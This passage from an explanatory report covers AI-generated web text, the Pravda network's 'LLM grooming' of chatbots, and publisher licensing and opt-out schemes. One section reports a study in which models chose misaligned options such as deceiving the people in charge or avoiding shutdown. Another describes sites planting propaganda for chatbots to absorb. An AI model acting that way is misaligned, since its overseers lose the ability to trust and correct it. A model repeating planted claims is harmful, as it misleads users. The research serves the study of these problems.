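| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web text helped every format, mostly by restoring the models' everyday common sense. When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mix beat the web dataset, and the best results came between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues had found that about 30% was best for rephrased pages. The two groups measured different things, which probably explains much of the difference. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that training on thousands of machine-made questions and tables gives a model an advantage on tests in those formats. That training does not necessarily make the model better at predicting ordinary prose.

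Variety in the training text mattered more than tidiness. In a sample of 10,000 maths rewrites, a model from the Qwen 3 family began 7,619 with "Problem:", a repetitiveness that Niklaus and colleagues call "template collapse". Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. In a smaller check, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen's, yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher.

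The results are good evidence that synthetic text doesn't ruin a model merely by being synthetic, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of unlabelled AI text collected in a crawl. A developer can discard a batch of 10,000 rewrites that all start the same way. If 10,000 site owners each publish one of them, the developer sees 10,000 pages from different sites and may not notice the pattern. The owners also write these pages to sell products or attract clicks, and nobody controls how many there are. Even the "web" half of the Hugging Face experiments came from FineWeb, whose recent snapshots already contain some of this text.

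### The Pravda network

Some people publish pages hoping that AI models will absorb them, a practice called LLM grooming. The most discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. By one estimate, it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people visit its sites.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten chatbots in March 2025. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to produce disinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of the 450 responses. In 56 responses, they linked to articles on the network's sites.

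Later that year, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, an audit of four chatbots. The chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable outlets have covered so little that a search finds mostly propaganda.

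The two audits used different questions and different chatbots, so the difference between 33% and 5% doesn't show that chatbots improved. A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for the false claim more or less openly. That is a reasonable test of whether a propagandist could use a chatbot, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see false claims.

Both audits are mainly evidence about retrieval. A link to a Pravda article shows that the chatbot's search tool found the article, just as Google and ChatGPT found Germain's hot dog ranking within a day. An answer that repeats a claim without a link could come from training, but the network mostly copies claims from Russian state media and Telegram channels, so the model may have learned them there. To test whether a model learned from the network, auditors would need a claim that appeared only on the network's sites. They could then turn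 off web search and compare models whose training data ended before the claim appeared with models whose data ended after.

If the data-void explanation is right and the problem is retrieval, a search company can lower the ranking of the network's sites today, and news outlets can help by publishing accurate information on neglected subjects. Developers would have to clean their data and retrain if the models had instead absorbed the network's content in training.

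### Stories about AI

Researchers can show an effect of training when they control the training text themselves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI systems affects misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge or avoiding shutdown.

The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of ordinary training text. They trained one on that text unchanged. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines, and filled the gap with more of the remaining text. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1% extra, made up of articles, stories and lecture transcripts written by language models. One model's extra text described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well.

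The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one good and one misaligned option. They had based 2,671 of these on articles and similar sources, and had written the extra training text about those situations. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching training text.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
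|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9% is striking, and it carried over to scenarios that the added text didn't cover. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less impressive, and it didn't appear in the textbook scenarios. Both figures are close to the 50% that a model would score by picking at random.

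The comparison between the ordinary model and the one trained without AI discussion is the most relevant to the real web, because it concerns text that people published for their own reasons. Most of that text came from DCLM, whose crawls end in 2022. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), data this old should contain little AI-generated text. The comparison is therefore evidence that writing about AI can affect AI models, but people wrote most of the text in this case.

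Developers train a model further before releasing it, partly to make it safe and helpful. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about good AI behaviour. The model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers aren't sure why, but further training may correct a habit more easily when a model has already learned to represent it clearly.

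The timing of the extra text also mattered. A model given 500 million tokens about good behaviour in the last 1% of training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given about ten times as much throughout training. Unlike a developer, someone who plants a page on the web can't choose to have it used at the end of training, although a page polished enough to pass the strictest filters may have a better chance of being included then.

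These models were small by current standards, and the researchers trained only one of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The models were also tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over many steps with real tools. Among the models trained on text about good behaviour, the average score on seven ability tests fell by two to four percentage points.

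Tice and colleagues also added far more text than the Pravda network could supply. If the network's 3.6 million articles were as long as the documents in this experiment (about 740 tokens), they would total 2.7 billion tokens. That is about 0.02% of a dataset the size of FineWeb, roughly one-fiftieth of the share that Tice and colleagues added. Filters would remove some of the articles, and many aren't in English. But a small share could still matter if the effect depends on the number of documents on a subject, which Tice and colleagues list as an open question.

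### Tracing an answer back to a page

Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies often treat their methods for selecting training data as trade secrets. Even developers who publish a model's parameters may keep its data private. For example, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, Meta has said that it used a quality classifier for Llama 3 but hasn't released the details of how it trained the classifier. Outsiders can therefore know that a company filters its data but not whether the filter removes AI text or favours it.

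Outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) reviews these methods and notes that they often do no better than random guessing when conditions change. To check whether a model had seen its unpublished material, the study used OLMo-2, an open model with public training data, and searched that data for every sentence of the material. This kind of search finds exact copies but misses paraphrases, which matter more when a chatbot may have reworded the page.

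Getting a model to recite a page doesn't prove that the page was in its training data either. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) makes this point in its title. For example, a popular descaling tip may appear on hundreds of pages in nearly the same words, so a model trained on the others can reproduce one it was not trained on.

Finding the page in the training data would not show whether it changed the model. Retraining the model without the page to check is rarely practical. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and the leading models need far more. Two runs on identical data can also produce different models by chance, and that difference is probably larger than the effect of a single page.

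## Payment, licences and opt-outs: results so far

Nobody can reliably trace an AI answer to the pages that shaped it, so publishers, AI companies and regulators have tried cruder ways to restore the incentive to publish. Some pay publishers, some try to bring readers back, and some only let publishers take their pages out of AI answers. Payment gives publishers a reason to write more only if it depends on their producing something new.

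### Licences for large publishers

A direct licence is a contract under which an AI company pays a publisher to use its work for training, retrieval or both. The sums can be large enough to offset falling advertising revenue, as at People Inc. But a licence for an archive pays for articles that already exist, and the publisher can spend the money on reporters, debts or dividends. No published study has tested whether publishers with licences produced more original work afterwards than similar publishers without them.

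Abu-Fadel reports that Google says about 400 publishers have joined its News AI licensing pilot, including The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Two news outlets have also reported that Google is testing payments for material it uses in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Abu-Fadel gives no payment terms for either programme, so the number of publishers is weak evidence of how much lost income Google is replacing.

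Licences don't bring back readers. Agarwal and Sen point out that a licence payment may offset lost advertising but not the subscribers, audience data and reputation that come with visits, and that it could leave a publisher dependent on Google. They suggest this might explain why Reddit has been hesitant to renew its licensing deal with Google. They also warn that large publishers can negotiate such deals and small ones mostly can't, which could concentrate money and visibility among companies that already have plenty of both.

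### A price list for crawlers

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) aims to let publishers license their content without negotiating each deal. It launched in September 2025, and version 1.0 followed on December 10, according to Creative Commons' *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* explains that RSL extends robots.txt with payment terms that software can read. A site can offer its pages free, ask for attribution, sell a subscription, charge for each fetch (pay-per-crawl) or charge each time a model uses a page in an answer (pay-per-inference). MediaPost's *Real Simple Justice* describes the RSL Collective, a nonprofit set up alongside the standard to license work on behalf of many publishers at once.

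Suppose the kettle site posts a price of one cent per crawl in its robots.txt file. A crawler that follows the standard reads the terms and either pays or leaves, but one that ignores them can still download the page unless the site recognises it and refuses the request. Some AI crawlers rarely check robots.txt, so posting a price there doesn't guarantee payment.

What sites charge for also matters, because several AI companies reuse stored copies. If a company fetches the kettle page once and uses it in 200 answers, the site earns one cent in total. Pay-per-inference would fix this, but only the AI company knows how many answers used the page, so publishers would have to trust its count or have it audited. RSL also lets a site accept attribution and a link as payment, according to *Really Simple Licensing*, but a link brings little benefit if hardly anyone clicks it.

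Charging Google is especially difficult because it uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a publisher that blocks the crawler because Google won't pay also disappears from Google's ordinary results. Radsch argues that Google is the only AI company with this power over publishers, since they can't do without its index. No one has published an evaluation of what publishers have earned through RSL, or of whether charging for crawls has led anyone to write more.

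### Staying in search, leaving the answers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has tried to loosen that hold. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the CMA to set rules for the company. On June 3, 2026, it imposed the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which requires Google to let any website withhold its pages from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from AI products outside search such as Gemini. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how people engage with their pages in AI features.

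Publishers will be able to withhold a single page or directory from AI answers. For example, the kettle site could withhold its test of six descalers but leave its general guide in. Google told the CMA that page-level controls would take nine months to build, so they may not arrive until about March 2027. Google announced a control for whole sites on the day of the CMA's decision and promised to extend it worldwide, according to *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026).

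The British rule has large gaps. Google doesn't have to remove pages that its models have already learned from. It may still use a withheld page if it finds the text in an open-source dataset. The CMA allowed this because anyone can use such datasets. A publisher that wants to keep its work out of the training loop therefore has to worry about every public copy. The CMA also didn't require separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or for training and retrieval within search, because it thought more controls would make the system too complicated.

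Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block the AI crawler. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but more costly, partly because a small extra load on each site would add up across Google's index.

An opt-out does not by itself generate any payment. Google has tried to restore some visits by adding more links within AI answers, along with previews of the linked sites (Hutchinson, 2026, *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*). No independent test has measured whether these changes brought readers back.

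### What a publisher gains by leaving

Agarwal and Sen doubt that an opt-out can do much, because Google usually still shows an answer, written from other people's pages, above the site that left. In their experiment, links inside AI Overviews brought only 7% or 8% of clicks, so a site that stays in gets few visits from being cited.

To illustrate the scale, suppose the kettle site appears in the results of 100,000 searches a month on which Google shows an Overview. Suppose also that it gets a tenth of all clicks to outside websites and earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits. In the experiment, users made 0.62 clicks per search without an Overview and 0.37 with one. The other numbers in this example are invented.

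| Situation | Visits a month | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|
| No Overview | 6,200 | $124 |
| Overview, site stays in | 3,700 | $74 |
| Overview, site opts out | About 3,400 | $68 |

The site loses another 300 visits by opting out and recovers none of the 2,500 it had already lost. This assumes that it also gets a tenth of the clicks on links inside the Overview, and that Google can write an equally good Overview without the site's content.

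The CMA says in its announcement that control will put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate" with Google. This argument has some merit. Before the opt-out existed, a publisher could fully refuse Google's AI only by leaving search, and Google had little reason to believe that a publisher would do so. A threat to leave only the AI answers is much easier to carry out.

The strength of a publisher's threat to withdraw depends on how much worse the answer would be without its pages. The threat has no force when hundreds of other pages give the same advice, such as to use citric acid. It is stronger for an exclusive investigation or the only test of a new product, at least until another site summarises the findings and Google uses that page instead. In its assessment of costs, the CMA doesn't expect withdrawals from training to reduce the quality of Google's models significantly, partly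 because Google has such a large index. If so, Google would have little reason to pay most publishers to stay in its training data, though publishers may have more leverage over retrieval when they report recent news.

Earlier experience in Europe isn't encouraging either. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that EU copyright law already let publishers refuse use of their content or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position undermined this right. They proposed compulsory licensing instead. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how its first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for content. By June it was promising to start that work sooner if necessary.

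Publishers would have more power if they left together, because Google would then have fewer good pages to replace them with. But each one would be tempted to stay and collect the citations the others gave up. A mass departure could also harm readers. Agarwal and Sen note that AI answers may get worse if high-quality publishers widely withhold their work. Companies that publish pages to promote their products have no reason to leave, so their pages would probably make up more of what remained.

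Leaving AI answers could also eventually lower a site's ordinary ranking, even if Google imposes no penalty. Agarwal and Sen suggest that appearing in Overviews and ranking well may reinforce each other. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria, but an objective measure of popularity could still lower the ranking of a site that fewer people see.

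### Regulators and courts in late 2026

In July 2026 the European Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's opt-out and what would persuade them to, with answers due by August 28. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, describes both options as unattractive, because publishers either supply summaries that may replace a visit or disappear from the part of the page that people see first. If the Commission publishes the answers, they will be useful evidence on take-up.

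The questionnaire relates to a wider dispute over Google's use of publishers' content, which the Commission has been investigating since December 2025. The investigation was still open in late October 2026, when five French publishing groups added a complaint. They say publishers have no effective control over how Google uses their work. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that the groups' public statement contains no traffic figures, although they say they have gathered evidence for the Commission. The investigation could end in binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's annual worldwide revenue. Publishers would not receive the fine, so only binding changes could directly alter what they earn.

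This investigation is separate from *Case DMA.100193* (2026), in which the European Commission found on July 23, 2026 that Google Search favours Alphabet's own services, such as its shopping and flight comparisons. The Commission fined the company €460 million, but AI Overviews were not part of the finding, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. Radsch reports that competition authorities in Brazil and India are also examining Google's AI search.

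American courts have so far given publishers little help against Google. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to make it let publishers opt out of its AI products. Mehta had heard no testimony from a publisher and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Agarwal and Sen's experiment has since supplied some evidence, though they stress that it doesn't establish an antitrust violation. According to Abu-Fadel, Mehta has also dismissed antitrust claims from the education company Chegg and from Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

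Copyright law is less settled. Dai and colleagues compare two American rulings from 2025 on training models with books. In a case against Anthropic, the court found that training on books the company had bought was fair use, which needs no permission, but using pirated copies was not. In a similar case against Meta, another court accepted the use of pirated copies but said the authors who sued might have won with better evidence. Neither ruling covers whether a search company may summarise a web page when someone asks a question. Courts assessing fair use consider whether the new use replaces the original in the market, so measurements of lost clicks could matter in later cases.

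### An illustrative fee per citation

Instead of paying a fixed licence fee, an AI company could share revenue with the sites its answers cite. The kettle site in the example loses 2,500 visits a month, worth $50 in advertising. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of those visitors would have bought a repair guide that earns the site $30. The site would then lose another $75 a month, for a total of $125. The fee per citation needed to cover this loss depends on how often the Overview cites the site.

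| Searches citing the site | Citations a month | Fee per 1,000 citations to replace advertising | Fee to replace advertising and sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40,000 | $1.25 | $3.13 |
| 5% | 5,000 | $10.00 | $25.00 |
| None | 0 | No fee is enough | No fee is enough |

If the company paid everyone $2 per 1,000 citations, the site would earn $80 a month in the first case and $10 in the second, although it lost the same number of visits in both. A site can also lose readers to an Overview that never cites it, and a site that had no readers to lose can still collect fees for citations.

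The fee also favours pages that are cheap to produce. At $2 per 1,000 citations, the test of six descalers, which costs $300 a year, or $25 a month, would need 12,500 citations a month to cover its cost. If a machine-written guide costs ten cents to produce, it would need 50 citations in total.

### Paying for text that machines like

A machine-written page that depends on advertising needs at least some human visitors, but one that earns a citation fee only needs to be cited by an answer engine. Including an invented statistic sometimes helped with citation in the laboratory tests, and repeating the model's own answer seemed to help in Druck and Smith's simulations. Citation fees could therefore pay people to publish answers that a model already gives, which would strengthen the retrieval loop.

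Original reporting could still do well where no other page has the facts. But an engine may cite the site that summarised an investigation instead of the newspaper that spent months reporting it. An AI company could avoid paying for spam by limiting payments to approved publishers, but that would shut out small sites again. No one has published an experiment that introduced a citation fee and tracked what authors then wrote.

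### Valuing what a source adds

A better payment would reflect how much a page improved the answer. The simplest way to measure this is to generate the answer again without that page and see how much worse it is. Suppose an answer about descalers is worth six cents for its test results and three cents for its advice on how often to descale. Page A reports the original test, page B repeats A's results, and page C gives the advice on timing.

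| Method | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one page at a time | 0 cents | 0 cents | 3 cents |
| Shapley value | 3 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Shapley value, with B always after A | 6 cents | 0 cents | 3 cents |

Removing pages one at a time gives A nothing, because B still contains the results. The Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a joint gain, avoids this. A page's Shapley value is the amount it adds when pages are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. A comes before B in half of the orders, so each gets half of the six cents. But if five sites copied the test instead of one, A would get one cent and the copiers would share the other five.

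The last row counts only the orders in which A comes before B, since B could not have existed without A. This method pays the tester in full, but someone first has to show that B copied A. Chan's proposal for audited records of where information came from would help show that. The method also takes a lot of computation, because ten sources give 1,024 combinations of pages, each of which needs its own answer and quality score. An engine could estimate the values from a sample, but answers vary from one attempt to the next, which would make small contributions hard to measure.

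The intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose would use weights inspired by the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for contributions that vary in amount. The calculation increases everyone's effort together from zero to its actual level and credits each creator with what their effort adds along the way. The AI company would pay the intermediary a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on creators' effort, and the intermediary would pay creators using the same kind of formula. In the model, this removes the originality penalty. A real intermediary could not observe effort, only the finished page, so Dai and colleagues offer the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

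Even a perfect calculation wouldn't settle whom to pay when volunteers did the writing. A Reddit thread or Wikipedia article may have dozens of authors, many of them anonymous, and licence fees normally go to the organisation that runs the site. That money could keep the site online, but it wouldn't replace the readers that unpaid authors write for.
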